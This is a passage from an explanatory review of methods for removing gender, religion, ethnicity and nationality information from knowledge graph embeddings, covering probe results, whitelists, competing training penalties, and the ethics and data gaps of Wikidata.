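Without usable information about nationality, the model is worse at predicting which languages someone speaks. Fisher and colleagues therefore drew up whitelists of predictions that were allowed to use a sensitive attribute. The whitelists covered 60 relations and 128 professions for Freebase, and 88 relations and 1,411 professions for Wikidata. For example, religion could influence the prediction "nun" but not "banker".

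For a whitelisted prediction, the model adds an attribute vector to the person's own vector. If a is the attribute vector for "Catholic", a Catholic's score for "pope" becomes

(h + a + r) · pope

Every recorded Catholic gets the same increase, a · pope. To train the attribute vectors, the team copied each sensitive triple, replaced the relation in the copy with a twin relation, and added the matching attribute vector to the person's embedding there. The team discarded the twin relations after training because they were no longer needed.

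Wikidata had about 12,000 professions, so the team used a program to build part of the whitelists. The program allowed religion to influence a profession if its description included a word such as "religious" or "divine", if it was a type of cleric, saint or religious character, or if its entry listed a religion. The team then removed the few false positives by hand. Choosing what belongs on such a list is an ethical decision that people have to make separately from the training method.

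Attribute vectors raised the median MRR of the whitelisted relations by about 25% on FB15K, 6% on FB3M and 12% on Wikidata. But they can improve predictions only for people whose attribute is recorded. Few people in Wikidata have a recorded religion, so the model would often have no attribute vector to add when predicting that someone is a rabbi. People with fuller records would benefit more, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

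### Accuracy and training time

On FB15K, the KL method was much faster and more accurate than Bose and Hamilton's filters.

| Method | MRR | Hits@10 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated TransE | 0.680 | 0.871 | 68 |
| Bose and Hamilton's filters | 0.426 | 0.655 | 533 |
| KL loss | 0.671 | 0.853 | 71 |
| KL loss and attribute vectors | 0.679 | 0.861 | 89 |

Results on the larger graphs were similar. With the KL loss and attribute vectors, MRR stayed at 0.684 on FB3M and rose from 0.493 to 0.495 on Wikidata. Training on Wikidata took about ten hours on a machine with 64 processors. Tuning adds to this time because each new weight requires training another model.

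The comparison probably overstates the harm from hiding attributes with filters. Fisher and colleagues trained the filter model with the settings of their own model, apart from the size of the filters and the debiasing weight. They didn't train a version with the filters but no discriminators, so the low accuracy could come from adding untuned networks to TransE.

The MRR of 0.679 may also be slightly too high. In the team's trials of different weights, the model with attribute vectors had an MRR of 0.675 at a weight of 1 and 0.660 at a weight of 100. The final model used 1 for gender and 100 for the other attributes, so its MRR should fall between the two, and the paper doesn't explain why it is higher than both. Even a drop to 0.660 would be far smaller than the drop with the filters. However, because FB15K contains duplicated facts, its MRR may not reflect the loss of some of the information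 that the treatment removes.

### What a probe could still recover

After training, Fisher and colleagues tested each set of vectors using a probe with one hidden layer of 300 units. The probe did better than guessing on the untreated vectors, and the last column shows how much of that advantage remained.

| Graph | Attribute | Guessing | Untreated | KL and attribute vectors | Advantage remaining |
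|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K | Gender | 76.7% | 99.0% | 76.7% | 0% |
| FB15K | Religion | 29.2% | 55.2% | 29.1% | 0% |
| FB15K | Ethnicity | 14.2% | 53.4% | 16.6% | 6% |
| FB15K | Nationality | 59.4% | 79.9% | 59.4% | 0% |
| FB3M | Gender | 77.8% | 99.0% | 78.8% | 5% |
| FB3M | Religion | 25.6% | 75.6% | 30.6% | 10% |
| FB3M | Ethnicity | 22.7% | 68.6% | 43.1% | 44% |
| FB3M | Nationality | 38.0% | 84.4% | 43.5% | 12% |
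| Wikidata | Gender | 77.7% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 91% |
| Wikidata | Religion | 38.1% | 84.3% | 69.4% | 68% |
| Wikidata | Ethnicity | 26.9% | 80.5% | 73.8% | 88% |
| Wikidata | Nationality | 23.9% | 74.9% | 64.4% | 79% |

The method worked well on FB15K and mostly failed on Wikidata, the largest and most widely used of these graphs. The paper describes the probe's accuracy on both Freebase graphs as very close to guessing, but for ethnicity on FB3M the probe was still nearly twice as accurate as guessing.

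Even the FB15K results don't prove that the embeddings contain no information about gender, because accuracy can't detect weak information about an attribute when one value is much more common than the other. Suppose half the vectors indicate a 40% chance that the person is a woman, and the other half indicate a 6.6% chance. The best guess is still "male" for everyone, so a probe would be right 76.7% of the time, exactly the baseline, even though people in the first half are six times as likely to be women. AUC, which Bose and Hamilton used, would reveal the difference.

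### Why the treatment failed on Wikidata

Because tuning the weights for Wikidata would have taken too much computation, Fisher and colleagues kept the FB15K values, including a weight of only 1 for gender. With these weights, the probe still recovered gender with 97.9% accuracy on both Wikidata and FB3M. When the team raised the weight for gender to 100 and the other weights to 500, accuracy for gender on FB3M fell to 78.8%.

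Higher weights would therefore probably help on Wikidata, but they don't work reliably. On FB3M, they lowered the probe's accuracy for religion from 58.8% to 30.6% and for nationality from 60.8% to 43.5%, while its accuracy for ethnicity rose from 33.4% to 43.1%. The paper doesn't comment on this increase.

A deeper weakness is that the KL loss checks only the model's own scores. If r is the "gender" relation and u is the vector for "male" minus the vector for "female", the two scores are equal when

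(h + r) · u = 0

Equal scores for "male" and "female" impose a single linear condition on a vector that may contain hundreds of numbers. For example, suppose u is (1, 0, 0) and r is zero. A woman at (0, 0.5, 0.3) and a man at (0, −0.5, 0.3) both score equally for "male" and "female", so their KL loss is zero. If other women and men follow the same pattern, a probe can still predict gender from the second number. Equal scores for 30 religions impose 29 such conditions, which still leaves many dimensions of a long vector unconstrained.

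Ordinary training partly corrects for this. It keeps adjusting "male" and "female" to fit the recorded facts, so u would begin to include the second number, and the KL loss would then act on that number too. The KL loss therefore has to remove gender from one direction after another. Fisher and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on the Freebase graphs but only ten on Wikidata, and ten may have been too few to finish this process.

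The two measures of leftover information support this explanation. On Wikidata, the average difference between people's scores for their true gender and the false one fell from 2.06 to 0.49, but the probe's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. The treatment therefore removed much less gender information than the scores alone would suggest. Fisher and colleagues recommend testing with a probe at least as powerful as any program that will use the vectors. Kraft and Usbeck give a compatible explanation, that related information in the vectors still allows the same bias.

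A model's outputs pose a similar problem. Hayder notes that film recommendations can reveal a user's gender even when direct questions about it are blocked. As a defence, Hayder mixed random films into the recommendations. This hid gender only partly, and it could remove more than half of the recommendations' value, as measured by the model's own scores.

### Whether hiding gender removes the stereotype

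Fisher and colleagues didn't test whether their 2020 method made "banker" less associated with men. They could have checked this easily with the update-based score from their 2019 paper.

In theory, fully hiding gender should weaken the association between professions and gender. Training associates "banker" with men when the average banker's vector differs from everyone else's along the gender direction, as the earlier example of skewed counts showed. If the treatment puts everyone at the same position along that direction, the difference disappears. On Wikidata, however, people's vectors still contained gender in other directions, and profession vectors could learn it there. An update-based score would miss some of this because it measures only the direction from "female" to "male".

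Chuang and colleagues argue that hiding gender in people's vectors leaves the link between gender and occupation in place. Their argument is strongest for graph neural networks, which can pass information from "male" through a person when computing the vector for "engineer". In TransE, training adjusts an occupation's vector mainly according to people's vectors, so hiding gender in those vectors should have more effect.

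### Training occupations to be neutral

Chuang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Fair-RGNN*, the journal version of their 2022 paper, instead reduce the association between gender and occupation during training. They add a loss to two graph neural networks, CompGCN and RGCN, which both score triples with DistMult. For each occupation p, the loss includes the length of a vector whose k-th entry is

(r_gender)ₖ (r)ₖ uₖ pₖ

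where r is the "occupation" relation. These are the same terms that add up to DistMult's update-based score, apart from the step size. If the penalty reaches zero, so does the update-based score. The penalty is stricter, because positive and negative terms can cancel in a sum but not in a length. Giving "male" and "female" identical vectors would also make it zero, so the loss includes a second part that keeps the two apart.

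The team tested gender and occupation on FB15k-237. Two measures cover the link between occupations and gender in the vectors, and two cover the occupations predicted for people. The table gives average gaps in percentage points.

| Model | MRR | Occupation–gender link: parity gap | Occupation–gender link: recall gap | Predictions for people: parity gap | Predictions for people: recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
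| TransE | 0.161 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL method of Fisher and colleagues | 0.135 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| RGCN | 0.170 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14.1 | 24.9 |
| RGCN with the new loss | 0.171 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| CompGCN | 0.222 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| CompGCN with the new loss | 0.224 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

In the table, the new loss lowered every gap for both networks without reducing MRR. It roughly halved the recall gaps in predictions for people, which is the most direct evidence that a training method can reduce occupational bias. But the paper gives the untreated CompGCN's parity gap for people as 5.1 points in one place and 0.13 in another. If the smaller number is right, the new loss increased this gap.

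TransE had smaller gaps in its predictions for people than either treated network. Its predictions may be fairer, or it may predict fewer occupations overall. An occupation that the model never predicts adds a gap of zero to these averages, which lowers them.

The KL method did worse than plain TransE on three of the four gaps. This suggests that hiding gender may not reduce occupational bias, but the comparison is weak. Chuang and colleagues don't say which embedding model they used with the KL loss, how well it hid gender, or whether they included the attribute vectors.

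They also tested nationality with data on professional basketball players, comparing Americans with everyone else and predicting salary instead of occupation. With CompGCN, the new loss reduced the parity gap from 25.0 to 12.6 points and the recall gap from 25.8 to 22.9 points.

### Other recent methods

Fisher and colleagues tried to hide gender, ethnicity, religion and nationality together. No method from 2023 or later in this literature does so, and the recent work mostly treats one attribute at a time.

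Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRACT*, proposed a simpler training penalty that needs no discriminator. It measures the distance between the average vector for men and the average vector for women:

total loss = ordinary loss + σ‖average for men − average for women‖

where σ is a weight. For attributes with more than two values, another version of the penalty brings all the group averages together. The method is easy to inspect, but equal averages don't guarantee that the attribute is hidden. If half the men are at −1 on some coordinate, half are at 1 and all the women are at 0, both averages are zero. A probe could still identify everyone's gender from the distance to zero.

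Guo and colleagues also proposed a version for vectors that are already trained. It finds the boundary that best separates men from women, then subtracts from each person's vector its component perpendicular to that boundary. Bourli's subtraction is similar but changes the vectors of occupations instead of people. Guo and colleagues tested their methods on MovieLens, where occupation was a characteristic to hide, so the experiments don't measure bias in predicted professions. They found a trade-off between removing information and predicting accurately.

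Sasaki did measure predicted occupations. The benchmark includes FairGNN, which trains a graph neural network against a discriminator. FairGNN narrowed the gap between Westerners and non-Westerners on YAGO, but on DBpedia the parity gap widened from 10.0 to 13.9 points and the recall gap from 9.5 to 12.9. Accuracy on DBpedia was low with or without FairGNN. The benchmark handles only one binary attribute at a time, so it can't test whether debiasing for nationality affects bias by gender or religion.

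In *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025) tested whether hiding one attribute affects another. On two of their three datasets, both from the Slovak social network Pokec, they used adversarial training to make occupation predictions fairer across regions, then tested how well a classifier could infer users' gender. This had little overall effect on how much the vectors revealed about gender, whereas in the MovieLens experiment, training against age alone had also hidden most of the gender information. A team that wants to hide several attributes should therefore test each one separately. Surma and colleagues also tried Bose and Hamilton's filters, which reduced the leakage of private attributes but considerably lowered accuracy.

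## Deciding which associations to remove

Every debiasing method needs someone to decide which associations it should remove. For example, Fisher and colleagues let their model use gender and religion to predict that someone is a nun, but did not let it use any sensitive attribute to predict that someone is a doctor. Researchers disagree about which associations are acceptable and who should decide.

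### Popes, generals and presidents

In *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs* (2018), Janowicz, Yan and colleagues extracted all popes, US five-star generals and US presidents from DBpedia and added their gender, which the graph lacked. They then ran AMIE+, a program that searches a graph for general rules. It found with very high confidence that members of each group are male.

All three rules fit the data, but for different reasons. The paper treats popes as male by definition. Five-star general is a rank no longer in use, so the rule about it can never produce a new fact. The third rule describes every past president, but no law keeps women from the presidency, and the rule conflicts with what most people now believe about future presidents. Janowicz and colleagues don't want a question-answering system to answer that only men can become president.

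The rule about generals applies to nobody else, but the same association can do more harm in an embedding. If the graph also lists the generals as military officers, training on their facts moves the "military officer" vector towards men, which affects the score of a woman serving today.

Janowicz and colleagues also warn that debiasing isn't neutral, because it applies social norms that differ between countries, and they ask whether the methods could be used for censorship. That possibility is most worrying when a powerful institution chooses the norms. A government that denies persecuting a minority could call the association between that minority and "political prisoner" a harmful stereotype and demand its removal. The prisoners' records would stay in the graph, but people might struggle to find them if a search engine ranked its results with the altered vectors.

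Kraft and Usbeck, who also use the presidents as an example, conclude that knowledge graphs may be used as sources of historical facts but not to infer personal attributes, because such inferences apply the exclusions of the past to new people. Sampling errors make this problem worse, but the argument applies even to a complete record.

The two papers agree that a model should not rule out a woman president. They differ mainly on which risk deserves more attention, the misuse of debiasing or the effects of leaving associations in place. Kraft and Soulier add a reason not to treat the unaltered graph as neutral: its contents already depend on who wrote it and whose knowledge they accepted.

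### A question about history

A program can answer "How many US presidents were women?" by counting triples, without using vectors, so debiasing the vectors can't change the answer. Deleting people's gender from the published graph would make the question unanswerable. The worry about censorship therefore applies much more to editing the graph than to training neutral vectors.

A model uses the embedding vectors to predict facts missing from the graph. For example, if the graph doesn't say who discovered radium, the model has to rank the candidates. If it associates physics with men, it may rank Pierre Curie well above Marie Curie, which would be historically wrong. Keidar and colleagues similarly give questions about historical figures as a case for removing gender bias, but they give medical data as a case for keeping gender because it can matter for diagnosis.

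But gender can be good historical evidence. If a model has to predict who sat in a parliament that admitted only men, it should rank men first. The decision to remove an association should therefore depend on whether a rule excluded women from the role at that time, and a triple alone seldom contains this information.

### A living person's missing profession

The best argument for using gender here is that it improves accuracy. Suppose someone works in a hospital's radiation department, and the other facts recorded about them fit a physicist and a nurse equally well. If Kronk's gender shares for the two professions hold among such people, the probability of "physicist" is 83% for a man and 12% for a woman. Picking the more likely profession would be right 85% of the time, compared with 50% without gender.

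The program would be wrong only about people who don't fit the pattern. It would identify every male physicist and female nurse, but no female physicists or male nurses. If editors accepted its answers, the next model would learn an even stronger association.

Newer data would help only partly. Standard TransE doesn't represent time separately, so 19th-century physicists influence its predictions about people alive today. Training on living people would give a more current gender ratio, but most of the errors would still be about women in mostly male professions. Kraft and Usbeck's argument is therefore stronger for this task, especially since the program could leave the profession blank.

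### How Fisher and colleagues chose

Fisher and colleagues made these choices in advance for their 2020 method, in whitelists. They labelled the relations and the 128 Freebase professions by hand, and selected the 1,411 Wikidata professions, about 12% of the total, using rules based on keywords, categories and recorded properties. They used the same three kinds of rule for all four attributes, but the paper lists the terms only for religion. It describes no search for professions that the rules had missed.

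Rules like these can show that a profession relates to religion, but not that it requires a particular one. A profession described as "scholar who studies religion" would pass the keyword test, though such scholars don't have to be religious. "Chaplain" is on the whitelist, and chaplains can belong to many religions. If most chaplains in Wikidata are Christian, the whitelist allows the model to score Muslims lower for the job.

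The whitelisted relations raise similar problems. The table lists some of the paper's examples, the likely reason for whitelisting each, and people the model could get wrong as a result.

| Relation | Attribute allowed | Why it helps prediction | Who might get worse predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Gender | Most recorded couples are a man and a woman | People in same-sex marriages |
| Political party | Nationality | Most parties operate in one country | Immigrants and dual nationals |
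| Mother | Ethnicity | Relatives often share an ethnicity | Adopted people and mixed families |
| Place of burial | Religion | Some cemeteries serve one religion | Converts and people without a religion |

Allowing gender for "spouse" may not work as intended. If a is the attribute vector for "female" and t is the vector of a possible spouse, adding a to the woman's vector changes the score by a · t. But the possible spouse is also a person, so debiasing should have removed gender from t. Adding a then wouldn't help the model distinguish between men and women unless the possible spouse also received an attribute vector, and the paper doesn't specify whether this happens.

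Using nationality to predict a politician's party is easier to defend, since a British politician is far more likely to belong to the Labour Party than to the US Democratic Party. But nationality can also affect which party the model predicts within one country. If most of the recorded politicians with both Turkish and German nationality belong to the same German party, the model could raise that party's score for other politicians with both nationalities. This would be a guess about someone's politics based on where they or their family came from.

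Fisher and colleagues present the whitelists as examples and leave the final choice to users. Keidar and colleagues offer their bias scores partly to address the warning about censorship, but a person still has to judge whether a high score reflects a legitimate association. A published whitelist with a reason for each entry would be easier to challenge than either approach.

### People whom the categories leave out

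Metilli and Paolini, in *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata* (2023), found 585 non-binary people in April 2022. That is about 8 per 100,000, compared with an estimated 360 per 100,000 in the population. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably determine whether most historical people had a non-binary identity.

Wikidata's "sex or gender" property mixes two concepts. From 2014 to 2016, Wikidata didn't classify "transgender female" under "female", so a search for all women missed trans women. Studies that compare only people labelled "male" and "female" still leave out anyone with a separate transgender value.

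Debiasing can treat non-binary people differently too. Fisher and colleagues' method equalises a person's scores for the two most common genders. For a non-binary person, "male" and "female" would become equally plausible, but the method would not limit the score for "non-binary", so the vector could still reveal the person's recorded gender.

People with several nationalities cause a different problem. A probe that must give one answer could predict "Polish" for Marie Curie and be marked wrong because the test label was "French", which would make nationality seem better hidden than it is. The method's description also doesn't explain which attribute vector to add for someone with two nationalities.

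Chuang and colleagues' 2022 fairness measure allows for many nationalities by averaging the differences over every pair. Thirty nationalities would give 435 pairs. But the measure needs clear groups, and an Asian American would fit two of the three nationalities in the paper's example, "Asian", "American" and "European".

For religion, the main problem is missing data, even for people known for their religious work. *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* used more than 650 profiles from an online archive to examine Wikidata's coverage of leaders in LGBTQ religious movements. Only about a third of the people profiled had a Wikidata entry, and 38.6% of those entries included a religion.

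A missing religion entry may mean that the person has no religion, that they keep it private, or that no editor has added it. Fisher and colleagues suggest that users could try to hide whether a person is a believer at all, but the graph would need to record enough non-believers. A simple triple also can't show that someone converted or that historians disagree about their faith.

### Combinations of attributes

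In the study of religious leaders, only 19 entries stated both a religion and a queer identity, or 9.6% of the entries for people who weren't listed as allies. In Wikidata as a whole, about 1.2% of the 6.5 million people in Kronk's data have a recorded ethnicity, and Radstok and colleagues found that under 3% of people had a recorded religion. If having one recorded is independent of having the other recorded, about 2,300 people have both. Thirty ethnicities, 30 religions and two genders make 1,800 combinations, so there would be little more than one person for each on average.

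In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) developed a statistical method to estimate fairness when groups defined by several attributes at once are small. They tested it on census data and on criminal justice records used to study predictions of reoffending. The method could make estimates from Wikidata more stable, but it wouldn't by itself correct for editors recording ethnicity mainly when it seems remarkable.

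None of the embedding studies discussed here reports results for a group such as Muslim women or Black men. The closest are two comparisons of men and women within countries, one by Das and colleagues covering 13 places and one by Das and Soni covering 21. Neither study tests whether a model treats, for example, Nigerian women worse than both Nigerian men and German women.

### Documenting the graph

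Kraft and Usbeck recommend publishing graphs with a description of how contributors chose the data and who those contributors were. They also want each set of embeddings to come with a statement of its intended uses and limits. They cite no experiment in which such documents made predictions less biased.

Incomplete reporting in the bias studies shows why documentation would help. For example, a short table of the religious groups' sizes would have let readers check Fisher and colleagues' 2019 rankings against the data.

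Documentation could also help with disputed facts. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment in which Demartini asked crowd workers whether Catalonia is part of Spain and received widely differing answers. Demartini suggested asking contributors for evidence and recording their demographic backgrounds. Asking for evidence seems safer, since demographic records would hold sensitive information about contributors.

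### Declining to predict

Fisher and colleagues accept that their debiased model can't fill in a person's unknown gender, ethnicity, religion or nationality. They consider this a minor drawback, because graphs often contain these facts and guessing the missing ones is likely to be controversial. However, Wikidata rarely records ethnicity or religion, so the first reason is weak for those two attributes.

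Wikidata's history supports the second reason. According to Metilli and Paolini, at least seven bots added people's gender during the project's first two years. Some used Wikipedia categories or library databases, while others guessed from first names or counted the pronouns in an article. Metilli, Melis and colleagues (2024) report in *Do you care about my gender?* that Wikidata gained gender data for more than nine million people over ten years, with significant errors that editors are still reviewing.

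Neither source gives an error rate, and the bots followed simple rules instead of using embeddings. The labels were also useful, because researchers couldn't have measured the gender gap on this scale without them.

A program could also leave professions blank. This would lose few correct predictions with TransE, which seldom predicts professions correctly, but more with predictors that use text. A narrower policy would leave a profession blank only when changing the person's gender would change the top answer, as in the example of the physicist and the nurse.

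### Recruiting more varied editors

A 2021 survey that Metilli and Paolini cite found that 75% of Wikidata's editors were men, 16% were women and 2.9% were non-binary. Kraft and Usbeck recommend recruiting editors from under-represented groups, including through edit-a-thons, where volunteers meet to add and improve entries.

There is some direct evidence that campaigns can change Wikipedia's content. In *Gender Divide in Wikipedia*, Langrock and González-Bailón (2022) analysed more than 11,000 articles to evaluate the campaigns Art+Feminism, which focuses on artists, and 500 Women Scientists. According to infoDOCKET's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* (2022), the campaigns added much biographical content about women, but structural biases still made it harder for readers to find.

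Entries with few links produce poor vectors, so editors would also need to add these women's employers, awards and other connections to the graph.

Keeping new editors may be harder than recruiting them. Kraft and Soulier report that other editors are more likely to reverse women's contributions, especially early on, and that some women and LGBTQ editors have received death threats. *Becoming Wikipedian women* (2025), a history of Wikipedia's Gender Gap Task Force, describes intense disputes among editors after July 2014.

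None of this research measures the effect on embeddings. Radstok and colleagues' experiment with added women comes closest, and its results were mixed. Researchers could test the effect of a real campaign by training the same model on copies of Wikidata from before and after it, then comparing how well the two versions predict the professions of women whose entries the campaign didn't change.
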